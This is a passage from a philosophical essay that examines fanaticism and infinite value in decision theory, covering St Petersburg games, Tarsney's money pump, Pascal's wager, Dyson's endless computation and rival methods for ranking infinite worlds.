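1. Take any payoff *x*₀, such as saving one life.
2. By fanaticism, there is a finite payoff *x*₁ such that a 1/2 chance of *x*₁ is better than *x*₀ for certain. There is also an *x*₂ such that a 1/4 chance of *x*₂ is better than *x*₁ for certain. Continue in this way, so that a 1/2ⁿ chance of *x*ₙ is always better than *x*ₙ₋₁ for certain.
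3. Toss a coin until it lands heads, and pay *x*ₙ if that happens on toss *n*.
4. For any *n*, this game is at least as good as a 1/2ⁿ chance of *x*ₙ and otherwise nothing, because it pays just as much on toss *n* and more everywhere else. By step 2, it is therefore better than *x*ₙ₋₁ for certain.
5. Since *n* could be any number, the game is better than every one of its own payoffs.

For a fanatic who ranks prospects by the expected number of lives saved, the smallest whole-number payoffs that work are 3, 13, 105, 1,681, 53,793, 3,442,753 and so on. If the first heads comes on the sixth toss, she can save 3,442,753 people. She would give up saving them to play again, even though the new game has a 50% chance of saving only three.

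A civilization with these preferences could waste its future without suffering any catastrophe. Given the chance, it would always trade the future it had won for another round, however good that future was. Every round of this game yields something, whereas a loss in Cowen's double-or-nothing game destroys everything and ends play. So if the offers never ran out, the civilization would keep playing and never live in any of the futures it won.

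Beckstead and Thomas point out that the game violates the very natural principle that one prospect is better than another if it is better than everything the other could lead to. The game is better than everything it could lead to, so the principle implies that it is better than itself, which is impossible. A fanatic can keep this principle only by giving up the one used in step 4, that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well in every case. Beckstead and Thomas find the step 4 principle even harder to reject. The game also has no fair price. Russell and Isaacs, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, note that every finite price is too low, while anything worth more than every finite amount is too much to pay, because the game is certain to pay only a finite amount.

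The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought the problem was unreal because, he said, anyone who offers the St Petersburg game is lying about the size of his bank. But the player cannot be certain of that, and any chance above zero that the offer is genuine has infinite expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas reach a similar conclusion for fanatics in general, that any chance of playing the game, however small, is better than saving any number of lives for certain. They call this St Petersburg obsession. For a fanatic who can save *x* lives for certain, however small the chance *p*, there is some number *y* such that a chance *p* of saving *y* lives is better. The prizes in the game grow past *y*, so playing it is better than saving *y* lives for certain. A chance *p* of playing is therefore better than saving *x* lives for certain.

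### The blue coin and the green coin

Tarsney uses games like these to build a money pump against fanatics. The version below keeps the same prizes. Blue and Better Blue depend on tosses of the same blue coin, and Green depends on tosses of a separate green coin.

| First heads | Chance | Green | Blue | Better Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | 1/2 | 3 lives | 13 | 105 |
| Toss 2 | 1/4 | 13 | 105 | 1,681 |
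| Toss 3 | 1/8 | 105 | 1,681 | 53,793 |
| Toss 4 | 1/16 | 1,681 | 53,793 | 3,442,753 |
| … | … | … | … | … |

The fanatic can choose Blue, which is final, or Better Blue, which she can swap for Green once she has seen its payoff.

1. Green is better than any of its own payoffs, and so better than anything Better Blue could pay. Whatever she sees, she will want to swap.
2. She knows this in advance, so choosing Better Blue would really mean ending up with Green.
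3. Blue is better than Green, because it has the same chances of larger prizes. She therefore chooses Blue.

If the blue coin lands heads on the first toss, she saves 13 people, but she could have saved 105 by choosing Better Blue and keeping the result. However the coin lands, she could have saved more people this way, so her preferences have led her to a result certain to be worse than one she could have had.

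She could avoid this by making a plan at the start and sticking to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. She would choose Better Blue, see that she could save 105 people, and refuse to swap because she had decided to refuse. Tarsney doubts that past decisions have this authority. It makes sense to keep a resolution against a temptation one knows is foolish, but here her considered and unchanged values favour swapping. A civilization would find it harder still, because the generation that made the plan might not be the one that had to keep it. The founders might be able to destroy the means of swapping. If they couldn't, their descendants would have the same fanatical values and no reason of their own to obey.

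Tarsney thinks the fanatic does better to accept that rational people sometimes make choices that are certain to turn out worse than an available alternative. Perhaps nobody can be sure of avoiding such choices when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, and the fanatic's only problem is that she cannot control what she will choose later. But rationality is supposed to help people achieve what they value, and here it guarantees that she saves fewer lives.

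The trap works only if there is no largest prize. If each game ended after 100 tosses, a fanatic who maximizes expected lives would choose Better Blue. Nearly all its expected value would come from its few largest prizes, and she would keep those if she won them. This makes the money pump less worrying in practice, though St Petersburg obsession would still make her give up any finite good for the slightest chance of playing a game without a limit.

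### Pascal's wager

The mathematician Blaise Pascal set out his wager in unfinished notes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* explains that he tried to show that believing in God is the best bet, rather than that God exists. He first argued that a gambler should stake one life for an even chance of winning three. But the wager's prize is "an infinity of an infinitely happy life", so Pascal concluded that the odds don't matter as long as there is some chance of winning.

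In modern terms, let *p* be the probability that God exists, and let *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ be any finite utilities.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | *f*₁ |
| Wager against God | *f*₂ | *f*₃ |

Wagering for God has an expected utility of (*p* × ∞) + (1 − *p*) × *f*₁, which is infinite for any *p* above zero. Wagering against God has an expected utility of *p* × *f*₂ + (1 − *p*) × *f*₃, which is finite.

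Pascal needed infinite utility as a premise. Beckstead and Thomas instead start from fanaticism about finite payoffs, and show that a fanatic must also be infinity-obsessed, preferring any chance of an infinite payoff to every finite one:

1. Suppose she can have a finite payoff *x* for certain, or an infinite payoff with probability *p*.
2. By fanaticism, there is some finite payoff *y* such that getting *y* with probability *p* is better than *x*.
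3. An infinite payoff is better than *y*, so getting it with probability *p* is at least as good as getting *y* with probability *p*.
4. By transitivity, a chance *p* of the infinite payoff is better than *x* for certain.

Infinity obsession is much harder to escape than fanaticism about any finite prize. Suppose a fanatic who ranks prospects by expected lives can save a billion people for certain. She would give that up for a one in 10⁹⁰ chance of saving a googol people, but not for a one in 10⁹² chance, so enough evidence against the gamble can change her mind. If the prize is infinite, she will take the gamble at any probability above zero, and evidence can lower the probability but not to zero.

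### Research without end

Beckstead and Thomas apply this to a distant future in which our descendants have reached the limits of technology. These descendants correctly believe, with great confidence but not certainty, that no one can ever achieve an infinite payoff. They can use their vast resources to create a utopia or to look for a way to achieve one. If they were infinity-obsessed, they would probably spend nearly everything on the search for an infinite payoff. Suppose every century of failure made success seem ten times less likely. After 10,000 centuries, the probability would have 10,000 more zeros after the decimal point, but they would still have the same reason to continue. They would stop only if they became completely certain that success was impossible, which might never happen.

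Even with a good chance of an infinite payoff, such a civilization would give up a utopian fallback to raise that chance slightly. Suppose one policy has a 50% chance of achieving the payoff and otherwise leads to utopia. Another has a 50.0001% chance, succeeds whenever the first does, and otherwise leaves people with nothing. When both succeed, they are equally good. When the first fails, it leads to utopia, but the second still has about one chance in 500,000 of the infinite payoff, which an infinity-obsessed person prefers. By that person's standards, the second policy is therefore better overall. This conclusion also assumes a simple version of the sure-thing principle, with only two cases to consider.

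Beckstead and Thomas think infinity obsession might change our present choices less than this suggests. A flourishing civilization is more likely to discover how to achieve infinite value, if anyone can, so protecting the long-term future may be the best policy either way. But our reasons would become very strange. The main reason to prevent climate change would be to give future people a better chance of finding infinite value. The main reason not to smoke would be to live until someone found it, and the awfulness of lung cancer would hardly matter. We might also be unable to tell which choices made infinite value more likely, and so have no idea what to do.

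A civilization devoted to the search might not look reckless. It would share some ordinary priorities, such as guarding against asteroids and wars and keeping its scientists healthy. But it would put the search first whenever the search and a good life competed for the same resources, so it would build concert halls only if music helped the scientists work.

### What physics leaves open

Wilkinson's donor hopes for a computer that can run forever by hibernating. Dyson (1979) proposed this in *Time Without End*, a study of how life might adapt to an expanding, cooling universe. The central idea, according to *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, is that a living thing's rate of computation is proportional to its temperature, but its energy use is proportional to the square of its temperature. As it cools, it thinks more slowly but gets more thought from each unit of energy.

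Suppose its temperature falls in proportion to *t*^(−3/4), where *t* is the age of the universe. We can divide the future into periods, with the universe 16 times older at the end of each than at the start:

- **Length:** each period lasts 16 times as long as the one before.
- **Thought:** the rate of computation is 8 times lower than in the period before, so each period contains 16/8 = 2 times as much thought.
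- **Energy:** the rate of energy use is 64 times lower, so each period uses 16/64 = 1/4 as much energy.

Total thought grows without limit, but the total energy never exceeds 4/3 of what the first period uses. Any exponent above 1/2 and up to 1 also allows unlimited thought on finite energy. But a creature this cold cannot radiate its waste heat fast enough. Dyson's solution was for it to think in short bursts and cool down during ever longer hibernations.

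Later work has made this much less likely. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), argue that if a cosmological constant drives the expansion, faint background radiation sets a minimum temperature for life. A finite supply of energy then allows only a finite amount of thought. The expansion is accelerating, and *The Beginning and the End* (2013) reports that Dyson accepted that his scheme fails if the acceleration continues. Krauss and Starkman think hibernation would fail in any universe that expands forever. A hibernating civilization needs an alarm clock, and if the clock breaks, nobody is awake to repair it. A finite computer also has to erase old memories to make room for new ones, which uses energy.

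Dyson replied that analog computers might avoid these limits. *Scientific Eschatology* describes one of his ideas for storing memories, which uses the angles between a finite number of objects, such as stars. These angles could hold more and more information as the universe expands. According to *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future*, Frank Tipler suggested instead that a civilization in a collapsing universe might steer the collapse to gain enough energy for an infinite amount of experience before the end. That would require our universe to stop expanding, and there is no sign that it will.

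A civilization might instead try to outlive its universe by making another. *The Future of Scientific Simulations* (2008) considers whether intelligent life could respond to the universe's slow decline towards maximum entropy by progressing from simulating universes to creating a real one. This is speculation about a very distant future, and one new universe might contain only a finite amount of good. But if its inhabitants could also create universes, and their descendants could do the same, the total might have no limit. *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations* suggests that no civilization is likely to last forever, but that one could send messages to later civilizations and so become a branch of an infinite tree.

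The most extreme possibility is a machine that does more than any ordinary computer could. A Turing machine, the standard model of a computer, completes only finitely many steps in any finite time, and no Turing machine can work out for every program whether it will ever stop. A more powerful machine might take half an hour over its first step, a quarter of an hour over its second, and half as long over each later step as over the one before. After an hour, it would have completed infinitely many steps. It could find out whether any ordinary program stops, and perhaps simulate infinitely many lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on the St Petersburg game describes a coin tossed on a similar schedule, and notes that the coin would eventually have to spin faster than light. That contradicts the known laws of physics but is logically possible.

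None of this is good evidence that an infinite payoff is possible, and some of it is good evidence against it. But a fanatic needs only a probability above zero, and physicists could be wrong about the acceleration continuing, about alarm clocks, or about the speed of light. Dyson also argued that nobody can calculate the universe's long-range future in detail without accounting for the effects of life and intelligence, which are hard to predict.

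Suppose a civilization gives hibernation a one in 10⁵⁰ chance of working, universe creation one in 10⁸⁰, and the infinitely fast machine one in 10²⁰⁰. It has to divide its resources in whatever way makes an infinite payoff most likely. If moving one more doctor from a hospital to a laboratory would raise that chance by one in 10⁹⁰, no finite number of patients could justify keeping the doctor in the hospital. The same reasoning would count against using starlight to warm people's homes, because an endless computer might one day need that energy.

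### Rival infinite payoffs

The best-known objection to Pascal is that other gods might offer infinite rewards too. Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason the same way. The philosopher James Cargile pointed out how easy it is to invent rivals, such as a different god for each real number who enjoys contemplating that number most. The rewards need not come from gods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mentions supreme pleasure machines that would give everyone infinite utility, whatever they believed.

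This is a serious problem for Pascal, who wanted to recommend one religion, but it gives a fanatical civilization no reason to return to ordinary goods. George Schlesinger replies to the objection that when several bets have infinite expected utility, we should choose the one most likely to win. Defenders of Pascal argue that some gods are more probable than others, citing reasons such as tradition or the simplicity of a perfect being. A civilization could likewise argue that hibernation is more likely to work than universe creation. It might switch projects whenever new evidence arrived, but it would always have another one to pursue.

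A gamble may also risk infinite harm. The philosopher Michael Martin imagined a god who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't. Similarly, a computer that ran blissful minds forever could also run tormented ones. If a project has some chance of infinite good and some chance of infinite harm, its expected utility is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. A fanatic can still prefer one project to another if it offers a better chance of the good and no more risk of the harm. If it increases both chances, she can't rank the two. She then has no clear reason to fund the research or to build hospitals instead, since hospitals also affect the chance that someone will one day build such a computer.

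### Why going for a beer has infinite expected utility

In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, Hájek (2003) develops an objection by Antony Duff that grants Pascal all his premises. Someone could toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so this plan has the same expected utility as wagering for God outright. So does a plan to wager for God only after winning a lottery or seeing a meteor pass through a mountain by quantum tunnelling. Someone who ignores the question and has a beer may still wager for God one day, so having a beer also has infinite expected utility. The same goes for worshipping the devil, since even a devil worshipper might end up believing in God. Every action is then equally good by Pascal's standard, so his argument gives no reason to prefer the wager.

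The objection applies equally to endless computation. Building a utopia has some chance of leading to an infinite payoff, since its citizens might stumble on one, so its expected utility is infinite, like that of the research. But burning down every laboratory and library also has infinite expected utility, because someone might rebuild them and then succeed. By this reasoning, the research is not required, but only because all choices are equally good.

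The problem can also affect people who think Pascal was probably wrong. If someone gives his premises even a tiny probability, multiplying that probability by infinity still gives infinity, so all her actions again have the same expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this Pascal's Revenge.

Bradley Monton's *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager* replied to the version with coins and dice. If the coin lands tails, the person is back where she started, so she has just as good a reason to toss it again. She will almost certainly get heads eventually and wager for God. David Robertson objected that she could make each attempt less likely to succeed than the last. If she rolls a 4-sided die, then a 9-sided one, then a 16-sided one, and so on, and wagers only if a die lands on 1, the probability that she ever wagers is just 1/2. Monton and Kenny Easwaran answered by imagining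 an idealized person who can roll infinitely many dice in any short period.

Hájek's objection defeats Pascal's calculation, but a fanatic has a simpler argument for nearly the same conclusion. Infinity obsession, as Beckstead and Thomas derive it, doesn't require her to multiply anything by infinity. Suppose she can either wager outright or wager only if a coin lands heads. The two plans are the same if the coin lands heads, but if it lands tails, only the first involves wagering, so the first has the better chance of the infinite reward. It is therefore the better plan, even though both have the same expected utility by ordinary arithmetic. By the same reasoning, a civilization that thinks research is more likely than utopia to lead to an infinite payoff must choose the research.

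Hájek also shows how to repair the calculation, for instance with surreal numbers, a system in which half of an infinite value is less than the whole. He thinks all such repairs fail as versions of Pascal's argument, because Pascal held that salvation is the best thing possible and that adding to infinity changes nothing, which doesn't fit a value that can be halved or increased. A civilization looking for endless computation has no such theological commitment, so this objection doesn't stop it from using the repaired calculation.

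It could still escape by giving infinite payoffs a probability of exactly zero, as a strict atheist does with God. Many philosophers think rational people should reserve that probability for contradictions. Hájek quotes a group of statisticians who advise, "Keep the mind open, or at least ajar." Under the usual rules for updating on evidence, a probability of zero never rises. If a civilization was certain that endless computation was impossible and then discovered that the expansion of the universe was slowing down, it would have to keep ignoring the possibility, even if trying it would take almost no resources.

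## Choosing when the universe already holds infinite value

An infinity-obsessed civilization sacrifices everything else for a chance of creating infinite value. Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* (2011) asks what we should do if the universe already contains infinite value. Suppose there are infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones. Someone who ranks worlds by their total value must subtract an infinite amount of bad from an infinite amount of good, and ∞ − ∞ is undefined. Looking at the good and the bad separately doesn't help, because she can change each by only a finite amount, and in ordinary arithmetic that leaves an infinite total unchanged. Both totals are the same whether she prevents a genocide or commits one. Bostrom calls this problem infinitarian paralysis.

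In a finite universe, however large, our actions can still change the total value. If 100,000 other planets had suffered their own holocausts, the Holocaust on Earth would be a small share of the total harm, but preventing it would still have saved millions of lives.

The problem affects more than total utilitarianism. Average utilitarianism faces it too, because nothing we can do changes average wellbeing in an infinite world. So do many views that recognize rights or special duties, because they include a duty to promote wellbeing when those don't settle the matter. The problem is also harder to escape than Pascal's wager. A person can reject the wager by saying that she doesn't want heaven infinitely much. Someone who thinks a world is as good as the sum of its parts can't give the equivalent reply, because her own theory implies that some worlds are infinitely good.

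This problem arises even if she is unsure whether the universe is infinite. If she gives even a 1% chance to a universe with infinite good and infinite bad, the expected total value is undefined whatever she does.

### Why space may go on forever

According to general relativity, the shape of space depends on its contents. If space is flat or curves outwards like a saddle, and has the simplest overall structure, it goes on forever. Askell (2018) reports in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* that satellite measurements of the oldest light in the universe fit a flat space. If every large enough region has some fixed chance of producing life, an endless space almost certainly contains infinitely many inhabited planets. We can see only a finite part of it because light from the rest has not had time to reach us.

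A second reason comes from inflation, the theory that the early universe briefly expanded extremely fast. It explains why opposite sides of the sky look so alike. In many versions of the theory, the fast expansion stops in some places but continues elsewhere, and new pockets of ordinary space keep forming forever. Each pocket may itself be infinite.

Neither reason is conclusive. A flat space can be finite if it joins up with itself, like a video game screen where a player who leaves on the right reappears on the left. Still, an infinite universe is a serious scientific possibility, unlike a magician from the Seventh Dimension.

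### Rearranging the same lives

A natural response is to stop adding up value and compare worlds person by person. If two worlds contain the same people, and some are better off in the second while nobody is worse off, the second is better (the Pareto principle). It seems just as obvious that two worlds are equally good if they differ only in who has which life.

In infinite worlds, these principles contradict each other. Carlsmith, in *On infinite ethics*, gives an example adapted from Luc Van Liedekerke, in which the same people exist in both worlds:

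| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | happy | sad | sad | sad | happy | sad | sad | sad | … |
| World B | happy | sad | happy | sad | happy | sad | happy | sad | … |

1. Persons 3, 7, 11 and so on are happy only in B, and nobody is worse off there. By Pareto, B is better.
2. Now pair the first happy person in A with the first happy person in B, the second with the second, and so on. Do the same for the sad people. Neither list ever runs out, so everyone in A has exactly one partner in B, who is just as well off.
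3. B is therefore a rearrangement of the lives in A, so the two worlds are equally good.

This cannot happen with finitely many people, because making someone happy without making anyone sad raises the number of happy people. Most writers keep Pareto and accept that rearrangements can matter when they involve infinitely many people. Insisting that rearrangements never matter has shocking results. Suppose there is one person for every whole number, positive or negative, and each person's wellbeing equals their number. If everyone's wellbeing fell by a million, each level would still occur exactly once, so anyone who held this view would have to say that nothing had got worse.

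Keeping Pareto has a price too. Askell combines it with transitivity and two assumptions about swapping populations. The first is that different people could have filled the places in any pair of worlds. The second is that such a swap never affects which world is at least as good as the other. Suppose 99% of the people on every planet are happy in a world called Sunny, 1% are happy in a world called Bleak, and nobody exists in both. Askell's argument then runs as follows:

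1. Suppose Sunny is at least as good as Bleak.
2. Make a copy of Sunny and fill it with Bleak's people. Put all of Bleak's sad people, and half of its happy people, in the copy's sad places. There is room, because even Sunny has infinitely many sad places. The other half of Bleak's happy people fill the happy places. Nobody has gained and many have lost, so by Pareto Bleak is better than the copy of Sunny.
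3. Make a copy of Bleak and fill it with Sunny's people. All of Sunny's happy people stay happy, and so many of the sad ones become happy that the copy of Bleak is better than Sunny.
4. The two copies differ from the originals only in who lives where, so the copy of Sunny is at least as good as the copy of Bleak.
5. Sunny is therefore at least as good as Bleak, which is better than the copy of Sunny, which is at least as good as the copy of Bleak, which is better than Sunny. By transitivity, Sunny is better than itself, which is impossible.

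A similar argument shows that Bleak is not at least as good as Sunny. So neither world is better, and they are not equally good. Askell concludes that most infinite worlds are incomparable in this way, and thinks it would be highly undesirable to give up any of the four assumptions.

If we allow rearrangements only when they involve finitely many people, we avoid the conflict with Pareto but still don't get a usable complete ranking. *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (Lauwers 2010) proves that any ranking of endless sequences of wellbeing that satisfies both principles either leaves some pairs unranked or has no explicit description. Mathematicians can prove that complete rankings exist by using the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain selections are possible without providing a way to make them, but no civilization could write such a ranking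 down and follow it.

### Comparing growing regions

Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed comparing larger and larger regions of two worlds. If one world eventually pulls ahead and stays ahead however much further the region grows, it is better. The table applies a simple version to two endless lives that Bostrom describes, counting forward from the first day:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | … |
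|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First life, value each day | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | … |
| First life, total so far | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 15 | … |
| Second life, value each day | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | … |
| Second life, total so far | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 12 | … |

From the fourth day on, the first life is always ahead. The method also ranks Sunny above Bleak if they have matching planets. It ends paralysis in ordinary cases too, because a world where we save ten people is ten lives ahead in every region that includes them.

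But this method makes the location of happy people matter in itself. Carlsmith imagines an endless row of planets, each a utopia, that never interact. If we pull them all an inch closer together, nobody notices, but a large enough region now contains extra utopias, and the surplus keeps growing with the region. The method therefore implies that the move is worth adding any finite number of hells.

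The method can even conflict with Pareto. Suppose every planet has three happy people and one sad person. Infinitely many of the sad people then become happy, infinitely many stay sad, and people move between planets so that each has one happy person and three sad ones. Everyone is at least as well off as before, but the method ranks the new arrangement lower because every large region has far fewer happy people.

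How we rank infinite worlds also depends on whether we compare them time by time or person by person. In an example from James Cain, everyone is immortal, and a sphere of suffering grows forever from a single point. At any moment, only finitely many people are inside it and infinitely many are happy outside. But the sphere eventually reaches everyone, so each person has a finite period of happiness followed by endless misery. A civilization that judged its policies by how each year went would prefer this to a growing sphere of happiness in a miserable universe, and so condemn all its members to eternal suffering. Askell and Carlsmith both think people matter more than times here.

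Finally, the method shows which world is better but not by how much, so we can't use it to decide whether a 70% chance of the best of three worlds is worth a 30% risk of the worst. Frank Arntzenius suggests working out the expected value at each place first and then comparing regions. This helps only if we can match the places in one possible world with those in another. A civilization choosing between new universes with different numbers of dimensions would have no obvious way to do that.

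### Averages and differences

Averages do provide numbers that can be multiplied by probabilities. If a universe looks much the same everywhere on a large scale, we can measure the value per unit of space and time in a huge sphere and see what it approaches as the sphere grows. Sunny scores far above Bleak on this measure. But saving a billion lives doesn't change the average, because a finite gain spread over an infinite universe averages out to zero. The civilization would still be paralysed about everything within its reach. Averaging also ignores size, and Bostrom points out that someone who cares about totals would have to correct for this by ranking every infinite universe with a positive average above every finite one, which is a form of infinity obsession.

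Perhaps we should ignore the total and count only the difference we make. A doctor who saves ten people has added ten lives, whatever happens in other galaxies. Carlsmith finds this a good enough answer to simple paralysis. Tarsney and Wilkinson similarly write in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that when we can predictably affect only a finite part of an infinite universe, many ways of extending total utilitarianism support reasoning as if the rest didn't exist.

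Bostrom sees two problems with the rule. First, it requires a person to do good even when, by her own way of adding up value, the world is no better for it. Second, it works only if she is certain that her effects are finite. According to current physics, we can affect only what light leaving here will eventually reach, which probably includes a finite number of lives. But physics could be wrong, and Askell notes that if cosmic inflation never ends, even the part we can affect may contain infinitely many people. If an action has a one in 10³⁰ chance of helping infinitely many people and the same chance of harming infinitely many, the expected difference it makes is again ∞ − ∞.

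The problem is more immediate for people who accept evidential decision theory, under which an agent should do whatever would be the best news about the world. An infinite universe probably contains infinitely many people very similar to her who face the same choice. If she gives up a holiday to save a life, that is evidence that they do too, so she has to weigh infinitely many lives against infinitely many holidays.

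### Ord's hyperreal sums

This trouble arises partly because ordinary arithmetic has only one positive infinity. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) replaces it with the hyperreals, a number system that contains many infinite numbers. The hyperreals keep the usual rules of arithmetic, so adding 1 to an infinite hyperreal always gives a larger number.

To value an endless series of benefits, he writes down the running total after each one and treats the whole list of totals as a single number:

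| Benefit in each period | Running totals | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 + 1 + … | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | ω |
| 2 + 2 + 2 + … | 2, 4, 6, 8, … | 2ω |
| 0 + 1 + 1 + … | 0, 1, 2, 3, … | ω − 1 |

The first list defines ω (omega), Ord's basic infinite number. Every entry in the second list is twice the matching entry in the first, so its value is 2ω. Every entry in the third is one lower than in the first, so losing a single benefit lowers the value by exactly 1, even in an endless future. If one list is higher than another from some point on, its number is larger.

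Marcus Pivato explored this approach in 2008, and Bostrom included a version that Ord had suggested to him. Unlike comparing growing regions, it handles uncertainty. Suppose one policy is certain to produce a future worth ω + 2, while another produces ω with probability *p* and ω + 3 otherwise. The second has an expected value of ω + 3(1 − *p*), so it is better if *p* is less than 1/3.

Sometimes, however, the value depends on an arbitrary choice. The running totals of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on. If the odd positions in this list determine the sum, it is ω/2 + 1/2, which is infinitely good. If the even positions determine it, the sum is −ω/2, which is infinitely bad. A device called an ultrafilter settles such cases by specifying which sets of positions are decisive. There are many ultrafilters, and no finite description can pick one out.

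Ord deals with this by accepting only the comparisons that hold for every ultrafilter. For endless series in time, this gives the same ranking as checking which running total eventually stays ahead, and it leaves the same pairs unranked. This fits Lauwers's theorem, since ranking those pairs too would require choosing something nobody can describe. Ord's method still shows how far apart two futures are. For example, adding 7 to one term of the alternating series makes it better by exactly 7 on every ultrafilter.

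The other main limit of Ord's theory is that adding up value across space requires a starting point. Bostrom gives the example of an endless row of places whose values are …, −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, …. If we start at −1 and add the values by moving outwards in both directions, the running totals are −1, −3, −5 and so on, which gives −2ω + 1. If we start at 1, they are 1, 3, 5 and so on, which gives 2ω − 1. Two civilizations a short distance apart, each starting from its own location, would disagree about whether their universe was infinitely good or infinitely bad. Time may have had a first moment to start from, but as far as anyone knows, space has no centre. Ord accepts that his theory needs substantial development before it can apply to a physically realistic universe.

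He also can't see how to apply it to a set of people with no natural order, so he applies it to places. This lets him rank a universe like Sunny infinitely far above one like Bleak, whereas Askell's argument makes them incomparable. Like the method of comparing growing regions, his method can prefer a world that is worse for some people and better for nobody, if the happy people in that world are closer together.

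### Why finer infinities leave fanaticism in place

With hyperreals, as with the surreal numbers Hájek considered, a 50% chance of heaven is worth half as much as a certainty of it. If an eternity in heaven is worth *k*ω, a probability *p* of getting there is worth *pk*ω.

But *pk*ω is still greater than every finite number. If *p* is one in a googol and *k* is 1, the gamble is worth ω divided by a googol. Since ω is larger than a googol times any finite number, the gamble beats any finite good, and Wilkinson's donor still has to fund positronium research.

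The same gamble also beats the St Petersburg game. Ord values the game by adding up the contributions of its prizes in order of size. With prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on, each prize contributes 1. There are about log₂ *N* prizes no larger than *N*, so the game is worth about log₂ ω. That is infinite but smaller than any fixed fraction of ω. When *N* is 10¹⁰³, log₂ *N* is about 342, while a googolth of *N* is 1,000.

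Even this ranking depends on a convention about how to add, and so would a civilization's choice between the two gambles. Ord notes that if we add toss by toss instead, each toss contributes 1 and the game is worth ω. A one-in-a-googol chance of ω would then be worth only a googolth as much as the game.

Distinguishing between sizes of infinity also creates new long shots. Ord estimates that the future of Dyson's hibernating civilization would be worth only about log(ω), because its waking periods become so rare, whereas flourishing without interruption would be worth ω. If so, a civilization that had secured endless hibernation ought to give it up for a one-in-a-googol chance of uninterrupted flourishing. If all infinities counted as equal, it could at least have reasoned that there was no point in gambling one infinitely good future on another.

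Ord acknowledges that his theory is fanatical. He suspects that the answer, if there is one, lies in limits on what morality can demand, so that people may sometimes choose a less good option. That would allow a civilization to keep its utopia, but gambling the utopia away would still be praiseworthy.

### Doing nothing, or trusting the wrong sum

A civilization that judged outcomes by simply adding up the value in the universe could waste its future through neglect. Suppose its astronomers conclude that space is probably infinite, and an asteroid is approaching. Deflecting the asteroid would take a great deal of labour and would not change the total value of the universe, so the government is indifferent between survival and extinction and sees no reason to act.

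Bostrom considers a rule that if nothing we do matters in an infinite universe, we should act as though the universe were finite, since only then would our choices make a difference. This rule would save the planet, but it is odd that the case for deflecting the asteroid would rest entirely on a possibility the astronomers consider unlikely. The full version of the rule also accounts for the chance that an action leads to infinite good with only finite bad, which brings back fanaticism.

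The opposite danger is to adopt one of these methods and follow it wherever it leads. Carlsmith describes a view that ranks universes with infinite pleasure and finite pain highest, and treats all universes with infinite amounts of both as equal. If infinitely many people lived in bliss forever, but each once got a speck of dust in their eye, the specks would add up to infinite pain. On this view, that universe is no better than one in which infinitely many people are tortured forever and each gets one lick of a lollipop. Someone who held the view would therefore trade the blissful universe for a tiny chance of one containing a single slightly happy lizard that lives forever, even if the torture universe would result from losing the gamble.

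Paralysis is probably the easier mistake to catch, because hardly anyone could believe that genocide makes no difference. A method that produces definite rankings looks more trustworthy, and its arbitrary parts can be hard to see. One safeguard would be to redo the calculation with a different starting point, ultrafilter or order of adding, and refuse to sacrifice anything important if the answer changes. Deflecting the asteroid would pass this test under growing regions, counting differences and hyperreal sums, as long as its effects were finite. But the test wouldn't stop a civilization from giving up a finite utopia for a tiny chance of ω, since an infinite payoff is larger than a finite one on every ultrafilter.

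### What this means for finite ethics

Carlsmith thinks infinite ethics ends the utilitarian dream of adopting a simple principle, such as maximizing total happiness, and accepting whatever follows from it. Infinite worlds have no agreed total to maximize, so even someone willing to accept any conclusion doesn't know which one to accept. He argues that if a theory will eventually break down in this way, it should be less attractive now. He also stresses that non-utilitarians face the problem too, since everyone needs a way to choose between an infinite heaven and an infinite hell.

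He also expects some principles about finite cases to become harder to defend. Many arguments for caring about the distant future depend on the assumption that it doesn't matter where or when people live. Using methods that compare growing regions means giving up part of that assumption, but it doesn't make nearby people count for more.

Ord draws nearly the opposite lesson, that it would be rash to change our values to avoid infinite sums when better mathematics may solve the problem. Economists have already discounted the wellbeing of future people for this reason, and decision theorists have capped utility. Both changes affect how we rank ordinary finite options. Wilkinson's *Infinite aggregation* (2021) also argues that we can keep theories that add up value even if the universe is infinite.

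Carlsmith has a strong case against anyone who claims that adding up happiness answers every moral question. The case against using sums for finite choices is weaker, because several of the proposed methods give the same answers as sums whenever our effects are finite. Tarsney and Wilkinson find that many of these methods also preserve the standard arguments for prioritizing the long-term future. However, they consider the remote possibility of predictable infinite effects a serious unsolved problem for those arguments.

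For now, Carlsmith would leave infinite projects alone and help humanity reach a wiser and more capable future, when people can better understand these questions. He says he would be nervous about anyone who quit a job preventing pandemics because of an argument about infinity. This approach protects the finite future for now, but it may only postpone the gamble. Carlsmith expects our successors to take infinite benefits very seriously, and if they turned out to be fanatics, they would be gambling with a much richer world.

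## A nearly perfect world and the upper limit on value

A rich future civilization could refuse to gamble itself away if there were a limit on how much any prize could count. Bounded utility, the orthodox protection against fanaticism, sets such a limit. A simple formula for it is:

*u* = *v*/(1 + *v*)

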